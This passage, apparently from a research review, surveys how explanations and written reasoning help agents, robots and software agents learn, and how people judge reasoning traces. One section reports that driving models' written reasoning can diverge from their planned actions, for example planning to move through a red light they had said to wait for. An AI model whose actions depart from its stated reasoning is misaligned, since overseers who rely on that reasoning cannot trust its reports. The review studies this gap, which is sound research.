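Their remedy allows for the possibility that the expert may have responded to any combination of the inputs. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ combinations, so the pedestrian and the brake light alone give four: both, only the pedestrian, only the brake light, or neither. A single network is trained with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it learns a policy for every combination. The agent then tries some of these policies and compares their total rewards. A policy that ignores the pedestrian would soon do badly. To avoid trying every combination, the agent estimates how much each input contributes to the reward.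 In the two control tasks, it found the right inputs within tens of episodes.

The agent can also ask the expert about the states where the policies disagree most. In the two control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, however, asking the expert did not work, and only trying out the policies worked.

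Later methods do without words in other ways:

- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that just repeat the previous action. Its method needs only recordings, because the designers already know which feature is misleading.
- *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a way to identify misleading inputs by changing the state in which an episode begins, without questions to the expert or knowledge of the rewards.
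- *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian will probably be looking at the pedestrian and not at the dashboard.

A record of someone's gaze is close to an explanation without words, because it links an action to what may have prompted it. Each of these methods adds a chance to experiment, an expert's answers or a hint about what matters, none of which a plain record of states and actions provides. A sentence can also provide such a hint.

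### Agents that learn to predict explanations

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* tested the effect of sentences on agents that learned from rewards. The agents had to find the odd one out among four objects, as in this example:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Triangle | Striped | Corner |
| 2 | Red | Triangle | Solid | Corner |
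| 3 | Red | Square | Striped | Centre |
| 4 | Red | Square | Solid | Centre |

The agent saw an image of the room, moved to an object, and received a reward of 1 if it was the odd one out and 0 otherwise. Object 1 is the odd one out because it is the only green one, while every other feature comes in pairs. An agent that overlooked object 4 could not solve the task, because among the first three, object 1 is the only green one, object 2 the only solid one and object 3 the only square one.

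During training, some of the agents also had to produce sentences. When an agent was next to an object, the correct sentence described the object, for example as a green striped triangle in the corner. After the agent chose an object, the correct sentence explained the reward. The choice was either "correct because it is uniquely green" or incorrect because other objects shared each of its features. A program generated the correct sentences from templates.

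The agents did not read the sentences but learned to predict them. Each agent's network had a memory of what it had seen. One part of the network used this memory to choose an action, and another used it to produce the sentence. Apart from terms that did not involve explanations, training minimised

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \lambda \sum_k \ln p(w_k \mid m)$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $m$ is the content of the memory, $w_k$ is the $k$-th word of the correct sentence, and $\lambda$ sets how much the sentences count (0.033 in the basic tasks). The second term works like the behavioural cloning objective, with words in place of actions. To predict "uniquely green" reliably, the memory has to represent the object's colour and the fact that no other object shares it. The part that chooses the action needs the same information.

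The researchers then tested all the agents without sentences. Guessing among four objects would be right 25% of the time:

| Task | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Grid seen from above | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| 3D room seen from the agent's position | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experiments, easy version | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experiments, hard version | 90.5% | 24.6% |

On the grid, agents without explanations mastered the cases where position mattered, partly learned those where colour mattered, and hardly learned those where shape or texture did. They relied on the features that were easiest to see. When only position and colour could matter, they learned as fast as the agents with explanations, so the explanations helped only when the important features were hard to pick out.

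### A reason that the rewards did not contain

Another experiment created the same problem as the water and the yellow sign. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while a fourth was not unique in any way. Some agents had trained without explanations, and others with explanations that mentioned only one feature:

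| Feature | Chosen by agents without explanations | Chosen by agents with explanations about this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The rewards followed the same rule in every group, so the explanations must have determined which feature the agents used. The rewards did not favor one feature over another, so the agents could not have learned this preference from their own successes and failures.

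In the experiments listed in the first table, the agents had to find out for themselves which feature determined the reward. Each episode had four rounds, and the feature stayed the same throughout. In the first three rounds, the agent had a "magic wand" that could change the colour, shape or texture of one object. Suppose all the objects are red striped squares, and the agent turns one blue and picks it up. If this earns a reward, colour is the feature that matters. If not, the agent can test shape in the next round. In the fourth round, the wand no longer worked. One object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, and choosing the one that was unique in the rewarded feature earned ten points instead of one.

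In the hard version, the objects start in pairs, such as two red and two blue. Turning a red object blue leaves the other red one unique, so the agent has to pick an object it did not change. Agents trained without explanations never did better than guessing in either version. Agents trained with explanations learned to carry out the experiments and use the results. The explanations named the feature that counted, but the agents could not use them as a shortcut because they never received them as input.

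### Why prediction worked better than reading

The researchers also gave some agents the explanations as input, and these agents did no better than agents without explanations. Agents that both received and predicted the explanations did worse than those that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy an explanation from input to output without working out what it meant.

An agent that doesn't know a language has little reason to use a sentence it receives, because the words are just extra inputs it can ignore. But if it has to predict the sentence, ignoring it raises the loss. The agents learned to predict the sentences well before they mastered the task, which fits the idea that the sentences helped them form the concepts they needed. Giving the agent the correct sentence just after it has tried to predict it remains untested.

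The content of the sentences mattered too, and random sentences were useless. Sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing led to slower learning in the basic task and no learning in the experiments. Learning to reproduce the whole image, which contains far more information than a sentence, did not make up for the lack of explanations. The paper suggests that the explanations in Tulli and colleagues' board game may have failed to help because they were unrelated to the task's abstract structure.

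*Tell me why!* is strong evidence that agents sometimes need explanations, but it has limits. The agents learned by trial and error, so the experiments did not test whether demonstrations would have been enough. The explanations were always correct, came from a few templates, and recurred many times during training, whereas a person who knows the language can learn from hearing an explanation once. The paper also acknowledges that enough data or more complicated training methods might have solved most of the tasks without explanations.

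The results also do not show that the explanations had to be in words, because nobody tested a numerical code that stood for "unique colour" or "unique texture". According to the paper, predicting such features without language would probably work as well.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Four of the same researchers and a new colleague then studied imitation. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to find out what causes what just by studying a record of someone else's experiments.

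In the simplest task, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a pattern that changed with each episode. The expert set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observed the effect on the others. It then received a target, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best action. The agents learned by behavioural cloning from the expert's record, which included the variables' values before and after each action but no explanations.

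The researchers left out of the training data every pattern in which D influenced E, even indirectly. They then tested the agents on patterns in which E depended mainly on D. The agents ran their own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Their choices matched the expert's better than four simpler rules did, including two based on correlations. So the agents had learned, from actions and their results alone, a method for finding causes.

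This worked only when agents could change the variables during the test and had trained on varied data. Agents that could only watch the variables did much worse. The original training set contained 1,277 patterns of influence. Agents trained on 428 patterns coped less well with new ones, and those trained on 195 did poorly.

Lampinen and colleagues then had agents imitate an expert in the magic-wand task. Agents that also predicted explanations learned the task, while agents that only imitated the expert learned much less. The agents that predicted explanations could also handle episodes in which all three features had the hard starting arrangement, although they had trained on episodes with at most two such features. When the features were confounded, these agents followed whichever feature their explanations had named, as the agents trained on rewards had done.

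A likely reason for the difference between the two tasks is that the agent received the variables as separate numbers, so it only had to discover how they were connected. A unique texture, by contrast, is a relation among several objects, which the agent first has to learn to recognise in an image. De Haan and colleagues' method similarly worked less well when each input mixed several features together.

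The last experiment used Chinchilla, an older language model trained only to predict text. The researchers turned the magic-wand task into text and gave the model four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model then had to play a game in which the third feature, texture, mattered. It could do this if the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and did so most reliably if they included both. Examples that showed only actions and results were enough for some success with the two familiar features, but not for the new one.

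The model received these explanations as input, an approach that had not helped the agents in *Tell me why!*. But those agents had encountered the words only in the game, while Chinchilla had learned what words like "texture" mean from a huge amount of text. So whether an agent can use an explanation it reads probably depends on whether it already knows the language.

An expert who works efficiently can leave out the steps that a learner most needs to see. In the main experiment, the expert always tested colour, shape and texture, even after finding the answer. When it instead stopped as soon as it knew which feature counted, the model did far worse in games where texture was the new feature. The expert tested texture last, so none of the examples showed the expert testing it.

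### Sentences that settle what a demonstration leaves open

In recent work on robots, words indicate which features matter and demonstrations show what to do about them. In the simulations for *Masked IRL*, a robot arm carried a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Five features could matter, and for each the person might want a higher value, want a lower one or not care. Leaving out the case where nothing matters, this gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible preferences. If the person's words show that only the distance to the laptop matters, just two preferences remain, staying close to it or staying away, and one clear demonstration can show which the person wants.

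Training penalises the learned reward for depending on any number $j$ in the state that a language model has marked as irrelevant ($m_j = 0$ instead of 1). The penalty averages

$$\sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\bigr|$$

over the recorded states. Here $r$ is the learned reward, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with its $j$-th number randomly changed. If only the laptop matters, changing the person's position should leave the reward the same, and the penalty is large if it doesn't. Simply deleting the irrelevant numbers worked badly when the language model had chosen them, probably because one mistake could remove something important.

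The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one that received the same instructions as ordinary input, so the difference came from how the robot used the words. As with the agents that predicted explanations, language helped more when it shaped what the learner paid attention to.

When an instruction is as vague as "Stay away", the language model interprets it by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person steered the arm around the laptop, the instruction probably refers to the laptop. The model's interpretations included the correct one 76.4% of the time.

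*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses corrections to change a robot's list of features. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot adds the distance to the laptop, widens this to all electronic devices, and drops an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a bowl. Demonstrations then determine how much each feature counts. A path around a laptop looks the same whether the person is worried about that laptop or about all electronics, so a demonstration can hardly convey the wider concern unless another device, such as a phone, is also on the table. An earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when the robot needed to widen one it already had.

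The robot can also give the explanation, as in a user study by Merker and colleagues. The 12 participants knew from the start everything the robot was supposed to do. Each gave demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after the robot told them which feature was unclear. With the full range of possible rewards scaled to 1, the robot's performance improved by 0.021 when people had heard the explanation. It fell by 0.018 when they had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot.

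Much of this advantage came from weighting the new demonstrations on the assumption that people had concentrated on the feature the robot named. Without this weighting, performance fell by 0.017 in the explanation condition too. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

However, the sentence did change how people behaved. Nearly all who were given it said they concentrated on the feature the robot had named, whereas those who watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem. Even so, only five of the 12 people preferred the explanation, while another five preferred to watch the robot, some because it gave them a specific path to correct.

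## Robots and software agents trained on actions with written reasoning

An instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" applies to a whole task, but a demonstrator can also give a reason for each action. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) proposed training agents on records of people thinking aloud while they act, such as Minecraft videos narrated by the players. They tested the idea on artificial data in a grid world. Other researchers have since trained robot arms, driving models and computer-using agents to write reasoning before they act.

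### Copying a solver's plans

The agent in the grid world carries out missions such as "put a key next to the blue ball". The world has nine rooms, and the agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it, never through walls or closed doors. The demonstrator was a hand-written program that plans and replans as it explores. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the program's current plan into a sentence, such as "open red door to explore". These "thoughts" contain information that the actions lack, since the program might open the same door either to explore or because the mission requires it.

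A Thought Cloning agent uses one network to write the thought and another to choose the action. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\alpha \ln \pi(h_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, h_{<t}) + \ln \pi(a_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, h_t)\Bigr]$$

where $m$ is the mission, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has seen up to step $t$, $h_t$ is the thought and $a_t$ the action. The second term is behavioural cloning with the thought as an extra input. The first term does the same for the words, and $\alpha$ was 2, so it counted double. The agents in the odd-one-out experiments also learned to predict sentences, but this agent's actions depend on the sentence it has just written.

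Hu and Clune trained every network from scratch and repeated each experiment five times:

| Training | Parameters | Episodes | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% |
| Behavioural cloning, more data | 20.6 million | 2 million | 91.4% |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9% |
| Behavioural cloning, both | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% |
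| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million | 96.2% |
| Thought Cloning network, actions only | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% |

Thought Cloning failed about half as often as the best version of behavioural cloning, so neither the larger network nor the additional data explains its advantage. The last row makes the thoughts look more important than they were, because that network had an unusual design and evidently trained badly without them. Its results also varied widely from run to run. Thought Cloning learned much faster too, but its learning rate was ten times that of the smaller behavioural cloning agent, which may account for some of the difference.

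The advantage grew on missions that were longer or more complex than most of those in training. When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions. It could therefore follow a good plan, and its main weakness was making one.

An early version of the agent trained only on the solver's perfect thoughts, so it never had to recover from a wrong one. In one test, it decided at step 53 to pick up a blue box and was still trying at step 2,880, when time ran out. A robot trained to copy demonstrations fails in the same way when it drifts into a corridor nobody demonstrated. Hu and Clune largely solved the problem by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

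Even the behavioural cloning agents got some help from words, because they read the mission. They had to learn what "blue ball" meant from what the solver did when given such missions, and they still completed more than 90% of missions.

### Reasons written for recorded movements

A program could print the grid-world solver's plan, but people who steer robot arms to record demonstrations usually leave no record of what they were thinking. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore used other AI models to write the reasoning afterwards.

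Their robot ran on a vision-language-action model, which is a model pretrained on images and text that researchers then train to output robot movements. Before each movement, it wrote a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer or action. For a task such as putting a carrot in a red bowl, the trace contains:

- the plan, which is to reach the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl and let go
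- the current step, with a reason (the robot has grasped the carrot, so it should move to the bowl)
- the direction of movement, also with a reason (the bowl is to the right, so move right)
- the positions of the gripper and the objects in the camera image

To produce the training data, a program worked out the robot's direction from its recorded movement over the next four time steps. Google's language model Gemini then wrote a plan and reasons that fitted that direction. The reasons were therefore plausible accounts of actions already taken, and the people who had steered the robot did not check them. Labelling 2.5 million transitions took seven days.

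Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials of each approach on a real robot arm, about half of them from an unfamiliar camera angle. Many tasks involved new objects or instructions:

| Approach | Familiar camera angle | New camera angle |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 44% | 30% |
| Plan and current step, then action | 48% | 48% |
| Full reasoning, then action | 66% | 64% |
| RT-2-X, a larger model with more robot data | 47% | 48% |

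The first three rows share the same pretrained model and demonstrations. Given standard errors of about four percentage points, the plan made no clear difference at the familiar angle but helped at the new one. The full trace helped at both.

Much of what the full trace adds is information about object positions. A list of pixel positions would not tell a person why the robot moved, but it makes the model locate the carrot before reaching for it. None of the variants had positions without a plan, so the experiment can't show how much the reasons themselves contributed. The positions also came from an object detector trained on other data, which gave the robot that learned to reason more information to learn from, but no more demonstrations.

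The written reasoning also let people correct the robot. On three of the hardest tasks, the robot succeeded 32% of the time alone. When a person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT revised the robot's reasoning to match, the success rate rose by 48 percentage points. The same kind of correction was much less helpful for the model trained only on actions.

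### Whether the robot has to write the text

The full trace made the robot slower, because it had to produce about 350 tokens before each movement instead of seven. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) asked whether the robot needs the text when it acts or whether the text helps mainly during training. They tested three explanations for the benefit: learning to write the text may teach the model to notice the right features, having the text may make the actions easier to learn, or the extra tokens may just give the model more computation.

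They trained nine simulated policies and ran each 13,500 times, then tested four approaches on a real robot with 111 trials each. For the policies with empty tokens, the table gives the range across three lengths:

| Training | Text when acting | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | None | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning before every action | Reasoning | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Same, but with reasoning left out of some examples | None | 76.4% | 60.4% |
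| Reasoning first, actions in a later stage | None | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning and actions in separate examples, mixed together | None | 69.3% | not tested |
| Reasoning as input, with no need to predict it | None | 70.3% | not tested |
| Empty tokens before every action | Empty tokens | 63.4% to 63.9% | not tested |

In simulation, the robot kept nearly all of the benefit when it stopped writing out its reasoning. The empty tokens made performance worse, so extra computation does not explain the gain. Training the model to predict the reasoning helped more than supplying it as input. This matches the odd-one-out experiments, even though the robot's model already knew English.

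Writing out its reasoning raised the real robot's success rate from 50.5% to 77.5%. Without writing anything, a robot that had learned to reason before it learned to act succeeded 69.4% of the time, and one that had trained with some reasoning left out succeeded 60.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were so alike that the model could memorise the reasoning, whereas the real ones varied more. Without the text, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. The 111 trials are too few to settle how much the writing itself matters. The gap between 77.5% and 69.4% is about 1.4 standard errors (p = 0.17), while the gap between 69.4% and 50.5% is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003).

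Later work also finds that robots can keep much of the benefit of written reasoning without writing it out. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on reasoning improved robots even when they wrote none at run time, provided the training text left out irrelevant details. In *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026), a model that compressed its teacher's written reasoning into short internal plans did better than the teacher. Some of the reasoning can also take the form of images. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) describes a robot that succeeded in 69 of 100 trials when it wrote only the current step, and in 67 when it only generated an image of the expected result. The full system, which combined images with written reasoning, did far better than either.

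A driving model's written reasoning can have little effect on the motion it plans. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), removing the reasoning slightly improved the planned motion in three of four models and slightly worsened it in the fourth. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a car waiting at a red light. The model's reasoning correctly identified the light and the need to wait, but when the researchers slightly altered other text in the model's input, it planned to move anyway.

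Therefore, even when training on reasons helps an agent, this does not show that the agent acts on the reasons it writes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests this in driving models by changing what they write. The solver's thoughts improved the actions of Hu and Clune's agent, so that agent passed a test of this kind.

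### Software agents trained with and without thoughts

A software agent may need dozens of steps to fix a bug or place an order, and a single click or command reveals little about the plan behind it. Developers commonly train these agents on records from a stronger model that writes a thought before each action. Training an agent on the same records without the thoughts shows how much the thoughts contribute.

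Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had Gemini 3 Pro carry out tasks on six websites, including a shop and a forum. They used 2,322 successful records to train a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, then tested it on 381 new tasks:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Actions only | 33.6% |
| Actions with full thoughts | 41.5% |
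| Actions with thoughts cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Actions with thoughts cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |

The actions alone added only 2.6 percentage points, or ten tasks, which could easily be chance. The thoughts added another 7.9 points. Thoughts that stopped midway were worse than no thoughts, probably because they taught the student to break off its reasoning and act. Longer thoughts were not necessarily better. The teacher completed more of the training tasks when it thought only briefly, which is the setting Lù and Reddy used.

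Two other comparisons also found that training with written reasoning helped. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), removing the reasoning from the training records of an agent that works through other programs' interfaces lowered its score on one measure by 18.4 points, and the drop was larger on harder tasks. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), models learned to predict the actions of real online shoppers. Adding reasons written by a language model raised most models' accuracy by 3.5% to 69% relative to their previous scores.

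The students in these experiments may have scored lower partly because they didn't think while acting, and not only because they learned less. Chen and colleagues separated these two effects, but these experiments combine them. A student that trains without thoughts will probably also act without them. In the shopping study, the researchers removed the reasons from both training and testing. *Simulate to Generalize* left an empty space where each thought had been, which would teach the student to leave it empty.

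An agent's earlier thoughts can hurt its performance once it has acted on them. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested an agent on 80 tasks and deleted its earlier thoughts from the history it received at each step. Its average reward rose from 0.627 to 0.718. Deleting only selected thoughts raised it slightly more, to 0.738.

### When written reasons do not help

Training on reasons can make an agent worse at simple, precise actions. According to Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, long reasoning often makes agents less accurate at locating the right button or field on a screen. The usual training objective helps to explain why. If $x$ is the screen and the task, $c$ the reasoning and $a$ the action, the model minimises

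$$-\ln \pi(c \mid x) - \ln \pi(a \mid x, c)$$

This objective has the same two parts as the Thought Cloning objective, but each part is a sum over tokens. In Yang and colleagues' data, the reasoning averages 210 tokens per step. If the action takes 20 tokens, fewer than 10% of the terms measure whether the model clicks in the right place, and the rest measure how well it writes the reasoning. To correct this, they give the action more weight and mix in examples without reasoning.

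Written reasoning does not always help an agent. *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025) reports that adding reasoning to the training data helped one version of an agent but left another about the same, depending on which parts of the network the researchers trained. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) found that reasoning at run time could mislead an agent that only had to find a named button, but helped when the instruction located the target relative to something else.

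*UI-Mate* (2026) describes a computer-use agent trained on some records with reasoning and some without. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports that written thoughts were useful even for single clicks when the instruction left something to work out. For example, if the task is to increase a quantity by one, the thought is "I need to click on the plus icon to increase quantity".

Written reasons can be useful even if they are not the demonstrator's own. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a method that detects clicks and typing in ordinary screen recordings and has a language model write four to eight sentences of "inner monologue" for each action, as if it were the person using the computer. That person may not have had any of these thoughts, but the text only needs to help the student predict the right action in new situations, and an invented reason can do that as well as a true one.

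### What the agent knew before the demonstrations

Lù and Reddy's student model completed 31.0% of the test tasks before it had seen their demonstrations. Its earlier training on text and images had taught it to read the task, the page and the button labels. The demonstrations also contained a lot of text. If the task is to cancel an order and the teacher clicks a button labelled "Cancel order", the state-action pair already contains something close to a reason for the click. An agent with no knowledge of language would see only arbitrary symbols in the same pair.

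The robots also had a head start from pretraining on images and text. Zawalski and colleagues also tested Octo, a robot policy without that pretraining. It succeeded in 21% of trials from the familiar camera angle, compared with 44% for the pretrained model that was then trained only on actions. Octo also differed in its design and robot data, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

Other experiments examine the role of language more directly, with mixed results:

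- In *LA4VLA* (2026), a robot model first learned to predict movements from written instructions and the robot's own position, without any images. After the same final training, it succeeded more often than models that had skipped this stage or had practised with images instead.
- *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) reports that training only on actions eroded the reasoning ability a robot model had started with. Adding questions and answers about images to the training data preserved it and led to more successes.
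- Zawalski and colleagues also mixed general image and text data into their robot's training, but it did not improve the robot's performance.

Pretraining could even help an agent with confounded features. Suppose the yellow sign in the hospital corridor reads "Caution: wet floor". A delivery robot built on a language model might connect the sign with the water because its pretraining included what people have written about wet floors. It might then slow down at an unmarked leak, although the demonstrations never showed water without a sign.

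When researchers say they trained such an agent on "state-action pairs alone", they are describing only the last stage of its training. A good result then shows that the agent did not need explanations of these particular actions, but not that it could have learned them without language. The behavioural cloning agents in Hu and Clune's grid world come closer to learning from state-action pairs alone, because they started from scratch, but even they received written missions.

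Researchers could test how much an agent relies on the words in its states by replacing them with arbitrary symbols. Removing familiar cues from a video game similarly showed how much people rely on what they already know.

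## Reasoning text that trains models well and that people find hard to follow

Text that helps a model learn, such as the pixel positions in the robots' reasoning traces, may be of little use to a person. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained language models on several kinds of reasoning text and asked people to rate the same kinds as explanations. The kind that generally trained the models best got the lowest ratings.

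### The same texts as training data and as explanations

The researchers used a benchmark called CoTemp QA. Each question lists dated facts about a person and asks what else was true of that person at the same time. For example, if a man worked for a university from 1965 to 1966 and for a museum from 1964 to 1975, the museum was his other employer while he was at the university.

They compared four kinds of trace:

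- **R1 traces** came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. The researchers kept only traces that led to the right answer.
- **Summaries** were versions of the R1 traces that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had cut to under 100 words.
- **Explanations** also came from GPT-4o-mini, which received the question, the R1 trace and the answer, and explained the reasoning as if it were its own.
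- **Verified traces** came from a program that filled in a template with the relation between the dates, such as "during", and the relevant fact. They were correct by construction.

The researchers trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with between one and eight billion parameters, to write a trace and then the answer. They also recruited 25 people for each kind of trace. Everyone read five questions with the model's answer and a trace, and rated six statements about the trace from 1 to 5, such as "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion". At the end, they rated how demanding the task had been. In the table, the second column gives the approximate length of the traces for one of the questions, and the third is the average over the six statements:

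| Trace | Words in one example | Rating | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 trace | 320 | 3.40 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.58 |
| Explanation | 200 | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 2.42 |
| Summary | 80 | 4.48 | 2.87 | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Verified trace | 40 | 4.77 | 2.31 | 2.86 | 2.42 |

R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B. Verified traces, which people rated highest, were worse for training the models than the other three kinds.

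### How much the ratings show

Bhambri and colleagues compared the ratings of R1 traces and verified traces with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every person in one group with every person in the other. Two groups of 25 make 625 pairs, so the test statistic $U$ would be around 312 if the groups did not differ. It was 176.5 for predictability, 175 for comprehensibility, 161 for interpretability and 178.5 for faithfulness, all with reported p-values below 0.001. For predictability, this means the reader of the R1 trace gave the higher rating in about 28% of pairs, counting each tie as half.

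The reported statistics contain several errors or inconsistencies:

- The introduction mentions 125 participants in five groups, but the abstract and the description of the study mention 100 in four. A fifth group may have rated deliberately incorrect traces, which the researchers also used for training.
- For frustration, $U$ is 176.5 in the text and 102.5 in the appendix, with the same p-value of 0.01287. For effort, a $U$ of 176 has a p-value of 0.00013. Groups of the same size should give similar p-values for such similar values of $U$.
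- By the usual approximation, a $U$ of 176.5 gives a p-value of about 0.008 instead of the reported 0.00022, though ties between ratings would lower it.
- The paper calls the ratings medians, but the median of 25 whole numbers is a whole number. They are probably averages.

The gap of 0.9 to 1.4 points between R1 traces and the other kinds is probably still real, but its cause is less clear. In the example, ratings fall steadily as traces get longer, and R1 traces were generally the longest. The summaries kept much of the content of the R1 traces in far fewer words and closed about four-fifths of the ratings gap between R1 traces and verified traces. People may therefore have disliked the length and hesitations more than the reasoning itself.

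Length may not be what helped the models. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that when models answered the same question several times, shorter traces were associated with higher accuracy. That result is about answering questions, not training, but it suggests that length alone does not make a trace good for a model. R1 traces also go through the dates one by one and include the reason each alternative fails, unlike the verified traces.

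The verified traces were a weak choice of readable training text. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same researchers also trained three of the models on questions and answers without traces, and all three did better than with verified traces. The experiment therefore shows that one readable template was poor training data on one benchmark, but it leaves open whether a text could both train models well and be easy for people to follow.

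### People tested on what they read

The participants rated the traces but did not have to use them for anything. In other experiments with explanations, ratings often did not match performance, so a low rating does not prove that people learned little.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, added the missing test. They gave high school graduates difficult questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian university entrance exam, along with R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants earned a bonus for judging correctly whether each answer was right. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and each person judged eight answers:

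| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Text rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| R1 trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

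People again rated the R1 traces lowest, but those who read them tied for the most correct judgements. These readers accepted more right answers than people who saw no text, and no more wrong ones. These figures do not give good support to Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. The conclusion fits the one-sided arguments better, because they led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. But with about 200 judgements per group, even the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% could easily be due to chance.

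A larger study, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from traces. It had 559 people solve ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. Some saw only a model's answer, others also saw a summary of its reasoning, and others saw the full trace before the answer. Summaries made people trust the model more but did not help them solve the problems. People did worse with long traces from an open-weight model than with the answer alone. All three groups overestimated how well they had done.

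The layout of reasoning can also affect how well people check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people reasoning texts in six formats and planted a single error in some of them. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the error in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also more often reported errors in correct texts.

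These studies test whether people can judge an answer. People seem to be much worse at understanding how the model reached it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces from two models on simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people then tried to pick which of four sentences the later one had depended on. They were right 29% of the time, while guessing would give 25%.

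In one example from the test, a model is working out how far a man runs each week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably choose the sentence that first gives this distance. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model wrote something else at that point. A reader can follow the arithmetic perfectly and still fail this test, so the result shows that following the argument doesn't help much in predicting what the model will write next, not that people misunderstand the argument.

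### Training on wrong and unrelated traces

If people cannot tell from a trace what the model relied on, the meaning of the words may matter less to the model than it does to them. One way to find out is to train a model on traces that are wrong. Bhambri and colleagues did this by putting the wrong relation and the wrong facts into the template, while keeping the right final answer. They used CoTemp QA and two other benchmarks, one made from real web searches and one from simple reading puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers:

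| Model and benchmark | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, dated facts | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, dated facts | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dated facts | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web searches | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, web searches | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
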